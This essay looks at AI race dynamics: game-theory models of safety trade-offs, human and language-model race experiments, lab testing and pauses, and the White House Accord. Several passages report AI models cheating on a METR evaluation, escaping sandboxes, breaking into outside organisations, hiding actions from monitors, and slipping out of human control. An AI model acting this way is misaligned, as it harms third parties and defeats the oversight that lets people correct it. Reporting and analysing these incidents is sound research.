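| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Going from two teams to five raises the risk in every column, but the reason depends on what the teams know. When teams know only their own capability, each sets its safety level at a fifth of that capability instead of half. The strongest of five teams is usually more capable than the stronger of two, but not by enough to offset this. When teams know every team's capability, the risk rises because five teams are spread over the same range of capability as two, which shrinks the leader's average lead over the runner-up from 2/3 to 1/3.

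Halving enmity lowers the risk because a team has less to gain from beating a rival. When all capabilities are public, the leading team can then maintain twice as much safety with the same lead. Doubling *µ* also lowers the risk, especially when capabilities are private. In that case, the winner takes serious risks only if it is weak, and a weak team can win only if all its rivals are weak too. When capabilities are public, the winner takes risks whenever a rival is close behind, which remains fairly common even after *µ* doubles.

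Extra teams can sometimes make the race safer, because the best team is then less likely to be a weak one. If each team knows only its own capability, and *e* is 0.5 and *µ* is 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

In this model, knowing nothing is always at least as safe as the alternatives, but private knowledge can be more dangerous than public knowledge. This happens in the last row of the table, where both *µ* and enmity are low. Every team is weak, and teams that know only their own capability all cut precautions deeply. If they can see one another's capabilities, even a small gap lets the leader keep some precautions, because the runner-up doesn't much mind losing. Comparing the formulas shows that, whenever *µ* is smaller than *e*, public knowledge is safer than private at any enmity below 1.

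Later work makes the result about information look less general. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, find that public information is less risky than private information unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small advantage nearly settles who wins. Competitors who see one another's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. The race in the 2013 model is fully decisive because the highest score always wins. How far its warning about information applies to AI companies depends on how decisive a small lead is in their market.

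### Splitting a fixed pool of resources

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that must divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Teams in the 2013 model also lose speed by being careful, but they don't have budgets. In the 2026 model, speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first. Safety delays AGI but lowers the chance that it leads to an existential catastrophe, which they call "doom". If the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put more of that total into speed, and AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

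A simple contest with invented numbers shows one reason more competitors can reduce safety effort. Firms spend a total of 60 units on speed, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of the total. With two firms spending 30 each, a firm that moves one more unit from safety to speed raises its chance from 50% to 50.8%. With five firms spending 12 each, the same move raises its chance from 20% to 21.3%. Each of the five firms also has less to fear from lowering its own safety, since it would build AGI in only about a fifth of cases instead of half.

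The model also predicts that when the number of firms exceeds a critical market size, they race even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative, whereas below that size a firm expects to gain from achieving it. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, quotes Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had stayed in the race, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

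For example, suppose AGI brings a 40% chance of catastrophe, which costs every firm 200, and otherwise earns its builder 100. Building it is worth 60 − 80 = −20, so a firm without rivals wouldn't build it. But if a rival is going to build it anyway, a firm that stays out expects −80. It would therefore rather win the race than stay out, but it would most prefer that nobody raced. This could explain how some executives can sincerely warn about AI, ask for regulation and invest billions in it at the same time, though it doesn't show that they are sincere.

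A worse catastrophe wouldn't change the firm's choice in this example. If the loss from it were 2,000, winning would be worth −740 and staying out −800, so winning would still be better by 60. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the same result for the timing of deployment. Every player bears the catastrophe, so its size cancels out of the comparison and deters no one. This holds only if the danger is the same whoever wins. Suppose a firm can win only by cutting safety, which raises the chance of catastrophe from 40% to 50%. If the loss is 200, the firm still prefers to win, with −50 against −80. If the loss is 2,000, it prefers to let the safer rival win, with −800 against −950. So a company that believes its rivals are at least as dangerous as itself has no reason to slow down, however bad the catastrophe would be.

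More money or computing power per firm always brings AGI sooner. With few firms, the extra resources can also lower the chance of doom once AGI arrives, because firms spend some of them on safety. When the number of firms is above the critical size, the extra resources raise that chance. A government that restricted computing power without considering the number of firms might therefore delay AGI but make it more dangerous. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then giving those that remain enough support to pursue both safety and capability.

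### People in a simulated race

Models like these predict what competitors would do if they calculated perfectly. To find out what people actually do, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, and 340 finished. Each played a company in a technological race against one other participant. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and also paid more immediately. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

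The player who had gone furthest won 100 units of experimental money, worth £2, and players who tied split it. But the winner, unlike the loser, could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Under these rules, players have a strong incentive to take a little risk. In a nine-round race, the average length, with a maximum risk of 90%, two players who always choose Safe tie and earn 59 each. If one player chooses Unsafe once while the other stays Safe, that player wins outright with a setback risk of only 10% and has an expected payoff of about 99. If both choose Unsafe in every round, they tie again, and each has an expected payoff of about 7.

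The researchers registered two main predictions before collecting data. They expected people to play Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and they expected people's general attitude to risk, measured beforehand by a choice between gambles, to predict how they played. But in the main sample of 338 people, participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time at both risk levels, and their choice of gamble did not predict how they played.

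The researchers added the 10% group after seeing how people behaved in the other two. Its members chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in the regressions, which cover the second round onwards. The groups also differed in other ways, with about 69% of the 10% group coming from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group.

The paper's main findings come from exploratory analysis, which looks for patterns the researchers didn't predict and so is more likely to find ones that arose by chance. The clearest pattern was that participants responded to their rivals' choices. In a regression on 2,888 decisions, the odds that a participant chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had chosen it. The effect was smaller in the kind of model the researchers had registered in advance, and it just missed the usual threshold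 for significance (*p* = 0.057).

The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. Being further behind predicted more Unsafe play after a round in which both players had chosen Safe. This effect was barely significant (*p* = 0.048) when the analysis controlled for each participant's first move, and not significant otherwise (*p* = 0.113). Among participants who had just played Unsafe, it was instead those further ahead who were estimated to play Unsafe slightly more often.

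A more basic limit is that every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much less risk people would have taken without one. Its results are evidence about how people behave within a race, and they fit the idea that one competitor's shortcuts encourage another's. To measure the effect of competition itself, researchers would need a comparison group that develops the same technology alone, or one with a smaller prize for finishing first.

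People also reacted to risk far less than theory predicted. Fernández Domingos and Han compared their results with a simulation in which players tend to copy whichever strategies earn more. At its main settings, the simulated players choose Unsafe about 99%, 98% and 2% of the time when the maximum risk is 10%, 60% and 90%. The simulation came closer to the human results only when the researchers made its players respond very weakly to what they earned. This mismatch is a reason not to treat the exact percentages from any of these models as forecasts.

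### The same race with language models

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, repeated the game with seven language models as the players. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports large differences between the models. In the first five rounds, the rate of Unsafe choices was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, which was close to the human rate of 56%. The three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

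Although the averages were similar, human participants varied a great deal in how they played, while most models kept to a few patterns. In the models that were told what attitude to risk to have, Unsafe play rose by between 50 and 98 percentage points from the most cautious description to the boldest. People's own attitude to risk, by contrast, had hardly any relation to their play.

The models may not have understood the game either. The researchers gave a detailed comprehension test to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a smaller model outside the group of seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but it updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. A model that makes such mistakes may choose Unsafe without weighing speed against risk.

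The team also ran small exploratory races with three, four and five players, which the human experiment didn't include. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither rate rose steadily with the number of players. But adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, so this is weak evidence against the theoretical models in which more competitors raise the danger.

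### How much depends on the assumptions

The 2013 model and the experiments share three assumptions that may not hold for AI companies: safety work slows development, only one competitor wins the prize, and whether a disaster happens depends only on the winner.

There are good reasons to expect safety work to slow development. Testing can delay a release, and Gan (2026) points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that safety and capability research use the same chips. But some safety work also makes a product better, such as training a model to follow instructions. How much safety slows a team matters a lot in the 2013 model. Suppose each unit of safety lowers a team's score by only half a unit. Cutting safety then raises the team's chance of winning by half as much, and teams that know nobody's capability choose *s* = 2*µ*/(*en*), up to 1. For five teams with *e*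 = 1 and *µ* = 2, the risk of disaster falls from 60% to 20%. If each unit of safety lowers the score by 0.4 or less, the risk falls to zero.

A trade-off between safety and speed therefore doesn't have to end in a race to the bottom. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a forum post, makes a similar case. It starts with a model in which two players divide their resources between safety and capabilities. That model leads to a race to the bottom, but the post traces this to unrealistic assumptions. Once some of these are removed, the incentive to cut safety depends partly on how much a player would lose if its rival won. For a real company, the incentive also depends on the kind of safety work. Competition should do least harm to work that customers notice and pay for, and most harm to work that delays a release to prevent rare disasters, since customers may never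 see the benefit.

The assumption of a single winner also looks too strong for today's market, where several companies sell competing models. In the 2013 model, a shared prize can be represented as lower enmity (*e*). If a company that comes second still gets 70% of what the winner gets, *e* is 0.3, and even five teams with *µ* = 2 take full precautions when none of them knows any team's capability. In the human experiment, by contrast, the prize of 100 was more than five times what either player could earn from nine rounds of both choosing Unsafe, which may be one reason why people took so many risks. However, a company that expects AGI to give its builder a permanent advantage may still behave as though only one can win.

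In the model in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), companies can share the prize. A company's share is *x*^*α* divided by the sum of *x*^*α* over all *N* companies, where *x* is higher the fewer restrictions a company puts on its technology, and *α* is how strongly a small advantage affects the result. A company at *x* = 2 facing a rival at *x* = 1 gets 2/3 of the prize if *α* = 1 and 8/9 if *α* = 3. If *α* is high enough, all companies drop their restrictions completely, even if they value the prize far less than they fear a catastrophe. Sharing the prize therefore makes the race safer only if a small lead doesn't bring a much larger share.

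Polborn also models a race in which the company with the fewest restrictions determines the chance of catastrophe, whether or not it wins. A company that is more careful than its most reckless rival gives up part of the prize without making anyone safer, so it loosens its restrictions. All companies end up equally reckless, and how reckless they are depends on the company that wants the prize most.

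Extra competitors can then make the race safer. The pressure to loosen restrictions is proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*² × *π*/(1 + *π*/*N*), where *N* is the number of companies and *π* is the value of the prize to the company that wants it most, on a scale where a catastrophe is a loss of 1. If *π* is 0.1, the pressure is about 0.024 with two companies and 0.016 with five, because each company's advantage counts for less in a larger field. Polborn concludes that two rivals are the worst case. This holds when the prize is small compared with the catastrophe, but at *π* = 10 the pressure is 0.42 with two companies and 0.53 with five. If a company values winning that highly, or hardly believes in the catastrophe, adding competitors makes the race more dangerous in this model too.

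Having more companies in the race also raises the risk if each company's system can independently cause a disaster. Suppose five companies each build a system with a 10% chance of causing one. The risk is 10% if only the winner's system can cause a disaster, but about 41% if any of the five can, even though no company is less careful. However, each company has more reason to be careful when any system can cause a disaster, because its safety matters even if it loses the race. Emery-Xu and his co-authors find that a race becomes more dangerous as the loser's impact on safety grows relative to the winner's.

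Maximum recklessness is always a stable outcome in Polborn's model, since no company gains from being careful alone. But when *α* is low enough, a safer level can also be stable. If all companies start there, none gains by loosening its restrictions, because the added danger outweighs the larger share of the prize. Companies at maximum recklessness would have to move to the safer level together, but each would then have its own reason to stay there.

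## Whether laboratories have cut safety under competition

Even if AI companies have cut some of their safety work, competition may not be the reason. A company may test a model poorly because nobody knows how to build a good test, or hurry because any delay costs money. Suppose a new model will earn 10 a month. Delaying it for a month costs even a monopolist 10. If a rival is about to release a similar model, the delay might also lose customers worth 40. Only the 40 is due to competition, but an executive who insists on releasing on time could be worried about either loss.

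Evidence might link a cut in safety to rivals if the people who made the cut gave rivals as the reason, if it closely followed a rival's release, or if the company's written rules made its safeguards depend on what rivals do. A stated reason is only as reliable as its source, and a company may find it convenient to blame others. A written rule shows what a company is prepared to do but doesn't show that the company has acted on it. Timing is the weakest evidence. Amar Ujala counted twelve major models in six weeks, or one every three or four days, so almost any decision now comes just after some rival's release.

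### Less time for testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given testers only days to evaluate its o3 model, compared with six months for GPT-4. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, people involved described less thorough tests and too few resources. Sources also said OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. That meets the test for a stated reason, though it comes from unnamed people and not from the executives who set the schedule.

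OpenAI replied that automated testing had made the work more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation could explain some of the difference, but if "days" meant a week, testers would have had to work about 26 times as fast to do as much testing as they did for GPT-4.

OpenAI didn't run some tests, which speed can't explain. It had committed to checking whether extra training could make a model useful for developing biological weapons, but the Financial Times reported that it had done this only with older, less capable models. OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini gave a result from this check for GPT-4o but none for newer models. A former technical employee also criticised the practice of testing unfinished versions of a model. OpenAI said these were nearly identical to the final versions.

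Outside testers made a similar complaint in July 2026. Some told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*) that they were getting far less time to test models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Axios connects this with American companies racing to bring out new models, but the testers also described problems that would exist without a race. Larger tests use more computing power, and researchers often share a single connection to the model that limits how many requests they can send.

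Good tests are also becoming harder to make. A customer asked EquiStamp, an evaluation company, for a more difficult version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which models would have to find serious unpublished flaws. Its chief executive said his team would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments for information about such flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each, or $1 million to $2 million for twenty. When METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried in June to measure how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete alone, the model cheated so often that the estimates ran from 11 hours to more than 270, a problem that more time before release wouldn't have fixed.

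Outside testing is voluntary for AI companies, and Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, blamed that for the short testing periods, limited access and expensive tests. "You have to stay on their good side," he told Axios. Competition gives companies more reason to restrict testers, but Chan's explanation would apply to a monopolist too.

Longer testing isn't always safer. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing them. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, argued afterwards that a misaligned model can do harm during training or internal tests, before it is released. If he is right, the time between the end of training and release is a poor measure of how careful a company is.

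### Warnings that OpenAI set aside

OpenAI's conduct before the Hugging Face attack is better documented. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times investigation republished by DT Next, reports that two employees warned executives months before the attack that OpenAI wasn't adequately monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models would come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security in response.

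The reporters saw the emails in which employees raised their concerns, so this is stronger evidence of haste than the 2025 account. But the executives cited the release date and named no rival. Joshua Saxe, chief technology officer of a security company, said OpenAI had "focused more on beating its competitors than securing its infrastructure", but he spoke as an outsider. The case shows that OpenAI put a deadline ahead of a safety measure. OpenAI may well have set that deadline because of competition, but the executives' reply doesn't establish that.

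Differences between companies also limit how much competition can explain. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and a critic of its safety record, called the incidents partly "an OpenAI-specific problem", caused by bad security and sloppy training, though he thought other companies were not much better. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models escaped test environments and attacked outside systems. Pressure that all four companies face could help explain why they all had such failures, but not why OpenAI, by the Times' account, had the most.

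In 2024, OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on the safety of future AI far more capable than people, after both of the team's leaders resigned. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) cites this as evidence that the United States and China are sacrificing safety to win a race. But according to the same paper, the researchers who left that year complained that commercial release schedules were taking priority over safety. That complaint is about OpenAI's products, so it gives little support to a claim about two governments.

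### Rules that refer to rivals

OpenAI's safety rules refer to its rivals. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company tracks and prepares for AI abilities that could cause severe harm. When OpenAI announced the revised framework that April, it said it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

The company attached four conditions. It would have to first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards at a more protective level, presumably more protective than the rival's.

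Suppose we could score safeguards from 0 to 100, and OpenAI stood at 80 when a rival released a dangerous system at 50. OpenAI could then drop to 51, as long as the extra risk was small. It might well be small, because anyone who wanted to misuse such a system could already use the rival's. If every other company had the same rule, they could all drop almost to 50. None of them could lower its safeguards first, but one careless developer without the rule could lead all the others to lower theirs. Polborn's model, in which the most reckless company sets the danger for everyone, leads to a similar result.

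Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the clause on rivals, including Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, also objected to a change that made testing for disinformation voluntary. That change has an immediate effect, whereas the clause has none until OpenAI uses it. OpenAI promised to acknowledge any use publicly, so outsiders should be able to tell when that happens. In the Times' account of the ignored warnings, the executives cited the schedule, not this clause.

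Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company requires as its models become more capable. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

OpenAI's clause applies only after a rival has released something dangerous, whereas under Anthropic's policy a rival need only be close behind. Amodei estimates that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, which suggests that Anthropic will seldom have much of a lead and so may seldom meet its conditions for pausing.

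This is the clearest case of competition weakening a safety commitment, because whether the commitment holds now depends partly on rivals' position. It doesn't show that Anthropic has since trained a model it would otherwise have held back. A serious defence of the policy is that if the most careful developer stops while others carry on, it may lose its influence. Tan attributes a version of this argument to Amodei, who has said that Anthropic needs to be at the frontier to have leverage over the industry's safety standards. Its weakness is that every company can make the same argument, and most believe they are the careful one.

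### When companies stopped

In the summer and autumn of 2026, companies with strong rivals also halted some of their most valuable work. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI said its pause in training models intended for release lasted two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

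A second pause followed in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI resumed training its frontier models on 1 October. During the pause, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. Some escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, using previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI repaired the flaws and tightened its network restrictions. It also said the agents had found no easy way to reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors.

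One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The day before OpenAI announced that training had resumed, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, described weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of these weaknesses to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

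Neither pause set OpenAI back much relative to its rivals. If rivals are about three months apart, eleven days is roughly an eighth of the gap. The pauses show that a company will stop briefly to repair a containment failure, but they are much weaker evidence about whether it would stop for six months because it didn't know how to align its next model.

OpenAI made a larger sacrifice at the end of September, when it said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, its newest model, because its own researchers had raised security concerns. Competition therefore doesn't always override caution. But OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, and it kept bringing out other products. The next day it presented a large set of them, including a personal assistant designed to act more independently (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

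In August 2026, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had also halted external cybersecurity evaluations and had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It had recently found that its models had broken into three outside organisations during such evaluations. In a simple count of safety tests, the halted evaluations would appear as a cut, but the company halted them to prevent harm rather than to catch up with a rival.

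The employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier* and Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* are weaker evidence of restraint than an actual halt would be. If anything, their appeals for everyone to slow down suggest that the people who wrote them feel competitive pressure.

### Whether smaller disasters slow a race

Tan argues that a "warning shot" won't slow the race by itself. Some people hope that such a limited disaster will frighten governments and companies into cooperating before a much larger one happens. In the paper's model, two states compete to deploy AGI first. *V* is what AGI is worth, *I* is the cost of deploying it, and *π* is the probability that it is aligned. If the AGI is misaligned, each state suffers a catastrophic loss of *D*. If it is aligned, the state that comes second gets a share *S* of the value.

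The state that deploys first expects a payoff of (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*, and the other expects *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*. As in the earlier models of a shared catastrophe, the expected loss, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same for both states and cancels out when the payoffs are compared. Going first is therefore better than going second whenever *V* is above *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*π*). But deployment is worth its risks only when *V* is above (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/((1 − *S*)*π*). Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region.

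For instance, let *I* be 10, *π* be 0.5, *D* be 100 and *S* be 0. A state would rather deploy than let its rival do so once AGI is worth 20, though deploying is a net loss until AGI is worth 120. Suppose a warning shot then convinces both states that the harm from a catastrophe, *D*, is 200. The break-even value rises to 220, but both states still deploy once AGI is worth 20.

A warning shot can even make matters worse. If each state puts the chance of alignment at 50% when it deploys and 45% when its rival does, each believes that going first also reduces the risk of catastrophe, and the value at which it deploys falls to 10. When *D*, the harm from a catastrophe, doubles to 200, that value falls to zero, because a state that fears a catastrophe more also has a stronger wish to keep the technology out of its rival's hands.

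OpenAI's pauses do not necessarily contradict this. The incidents that led to them were far smaller than Tan's examples of warning shots, which include a power cut to hospitals and the release of an engineered pathogen. The losses were also unequal. The incidents damaged OpenAI's reputation in particular, and the company had to notify more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. In Tan's model, a loss that falls only on the state or company that deploys first does not cancel out. In the example, if a catastrophe caused the first to deploy an extra loss of 50, the value at which it deploys would rise from 20 to 70.

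Sharing the prize has a similar effect. If the runner-up gets 40% of the value, the threshold rises from 20 to 100, and with an equal split, neither state has any reason to hurry. AI companies already share a market, so Tan's prediction should apply less strongly to them than to two states that each fear total defeat.

The 2026 incidents therefore refute the broad claim that accidents never slow anyone down, but not Tan's narrower claim. OpenAI paused training, made repairs and resumed within weeks, with the same rivals and much the same reward for being first. Tan would find it much harder to explain a company giving up its place in the race for a year after an accident if it faced no new liability and got no share of its rivals' profits.

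### Whether competition can reward safety

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made the case for competition at the White House: "Safety is how trust is earned." A bank won't want an agent that accesses other companies' computers without permission, and regulators may restrict the company that sells it. On this view, a careful developer should win customers from a careless one.

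Thorough safety testing pays for itself only if enough customers can tell which products have had it. Suppose the testing costs a company 10 and would bring in 25 if every customer noticed it. If half of them notice, it brings in 12.5, which covers the cost, but if only a third notice, it brings in about 8, which doesn't.

Customers can't see most of the safety measures that companies have reportedly cut. They don't know how closely OpenAI monitors models during internal tests, or how many days it gives outside testers. Even victims can miss a failure, as did two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models broke into. Anthropic itself found the intrusions only when it searched the records of 141,006 test runs. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack had prompted that search, which gives some support to the idea that companies can push one another towards safety.

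The timing of OpenAI's repairs also fits the argument fairly well. Executives dismissed warnings while the problem was private, then stopped training and withheld a model after the attacks set off a worldwide debate. Public attention seems to have given the company more reason to be cautious, but only after its models had harmed others.

Rivals and outside researchers can expose hidden weaknesses sooner, though OpenAI hasn't always rewarded them generously. Researchers at the security company Hacktron used one of Anthropic's models to find a way into OpenAI's systems. OpenAI's head of information security first called it "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths, but he later apologised, and the company paid them $6,500. It paid another group $500 for finding a flaw that exposed a user's private chats on a compromised device, though fixing that flaw was probably worth much more to customers.

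Investors don't appear to have punished the companies much. Within weeks of disclosing its worst failures, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Basu also describes a leaked prospectus in which Anthropic set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors may have believed the companies would fix their problems. They may also have reasoned that a catastrophe would ruin their other investments whichever company they backed, so the risk didn't affect their choice, as in Tan's cancellation argument.

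Altman said OpenAI would put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". If public shareholders reliably rewarded safety, a company worried about safety would have less reason to wait.

Regulators can reward safety even when customers can't see it. In April 2025, The Decoder noted that OpenAI and its competitors had made only voluntary testing commitments to the American and British authorities, while European rules due later that year would require formal risk evaluations of the most powerful models. A legal requirement protects a careful company from rivals that would otherwise save time by skipping the same work.

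### The White House Accord

The American government has so far preferred promises to requirements. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding".

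Each company agreed to four layers of control, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes. It will monitor its models during training and use for dangerous abilities and for attempts to hack other systems. An internal team will check that the monitoring works, and so will an independent outside auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the board will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common safety standards.

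A joint agreement could in principle stop companies from undercutting one another's safety. In the earlier two-company example, a company gained 15 by cutting its testing alone, so a penalty above 15, if certain, would have kept both testing. The Accord carries no penalty. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that it also names no agency to supervise the companies, sets no standard for who counts as an independent auditor, and doesn't require anyone to publish the results. A company that cut its testing might therefore lose nothing, and its rivals might never find out. In Gan's model, too, the Accord does not slow the race.

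The Accord could still matter as a first step. The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Amodei called the Accord "a start", whereas David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, presented it as proof that the companies were already taking responsibility. In June, Trump had ordered a voluntary system under which the government would examine frontier models before release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the Accord as a move away from that approach and towards letting the companies regulate themselves. On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days.

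The promises became more definite on 3 December, when officials met the companies, with SpaceX now representing xAI. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the dates the White House announced. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will implement its controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place and will "aim" to have held its board committee's first meeting.

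Outsiders will be able to check whether the companies meet most of these dates. The audits will be harder to judge because each company chooses and pays its own auditor and may keep the report private. The Accord also does not specify what a board committee must do if the auditor finds a serious problem shortly before a release. OpenAI's executives faced a similar choice when employees warned them about monitoring, and they kept to the schedule.

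## Whether it matters who wins

Companies and governments racing to build advanced AI often say that someone worse would win if they slowed down. This is a good reason to race only if the winner can control the AI it builds. Several writers argue that, with today's safety methods, nobody could control an AI far beyond human ability, so a race to build one would end in the same disaster whoever won.

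### The argument, premise by premise

The argument has four premises:

1. Nobody yet knows how to keep a superintelligent AI under control.
2. A developer that cannot control its AI cannot use it to carry out its own plans, good or bad.
3. An AI out of control would harm everyone, including the people who built it.
4. The chance of losing control is about the same whoever builds it first.

If all four are true, solving the control problem before anyone builds a superintelligence matters much more than who builds it.

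Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Soares, its president, hold the most extreme version of the view that it doesn't matter who wins. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), quoted in Lawfare, they write that if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die." AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) says they expect loss of control by default. Their claim covers only AI built with roughly today's knowledge, so it would no longer apply if researchers learned how to control a superintelligence.

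Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, makes an argument that requires only a substantial risk of disaster. In an ordinary arms race one side can get ahead and win, she wrote in Time in 2023, but with AI "the winner may be advanced AI itself". She compares the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get across by stepping carefully, but one person sprints because he thinks Bob might sprint and would be less careful. She adds that most people have little reason to care whether Meta beats Microsoft, though those companies' researchers and investors may care a lot.

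The fact that people are racing to build advanced AI doesn't show that racing benefits them, though many take it as proof. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) illustrates this with several cities dragging wooden horses through their gates, each afraid that an enemy will get its horse inside first. Nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers, and the other cities' haste is no evidence either way. Similarly, OpenAI's shortened tests show that companies feel pressure to be first, but they don't show that being first would be good for OpenAI.

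Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumption that makes states want to race also makes racing more dangerous. The assumption is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. For that to happen, they argue, its abilities would have to jump very quickly, since otherwise rivals would keep up or step in. But a quick jump would leave the least time to develop methods of control, and losing control of an AI that could defeat any army would be as dangerous to its owner as to anyone else. They take no position on how likely a loss of control is.

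### Building and pausing

The argument becomes easier to test with a payoff table. Suppose two rivals each decide whether to build a superintelligence or to pause. Winning with an AI that works as intended is worth *W*, and losing to a rival whose AI works is worth *L*. A disaster is worth *D* to both, where *D* is negative. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability *q*. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first, and if neither builds, each gets 0. One side's expected payoffs are then:

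| | Rival pauses | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0 | (1 − *q*)*L* + *qD* |
| Build | (1 − *q*)*W* + *qD* | (1 − *q*)(*W* + *L*)/2 + *qD* |

If the rival pauses, pausing is better whenever (1 − *q*)*W* + *qD* is below zero. This happens when *q* is above *W*/(*W* + |*D*|), where |*D*| is the size of the disaster. The threshold is 50% if a disaster is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is ninety-nine times as bad. The value of losing, *L*, doesn't appear in the formula, so someone who dreads a rival's victory has no more reason than anyone else to build if the rival has really stopped.

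For example, let *W* be 10, *L* be −10 and *D* be −90, so that the threshold is 10%:

| *q* | Both pause | Build alone | Pause while the rival builds | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 5 | −14 | −4.5 |
| 20% | 0 | −10 | −26 | −18 |

At 5%, each side does better by building, no matter what the other does, so both end up at −4.5 when they could have had 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, each side does best by copying the other. Both pausing and both building are then Nash equilibria, and both sides prefer pausing. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma and think it describes a race to superintelligence better than a prisoner's dilemma does.

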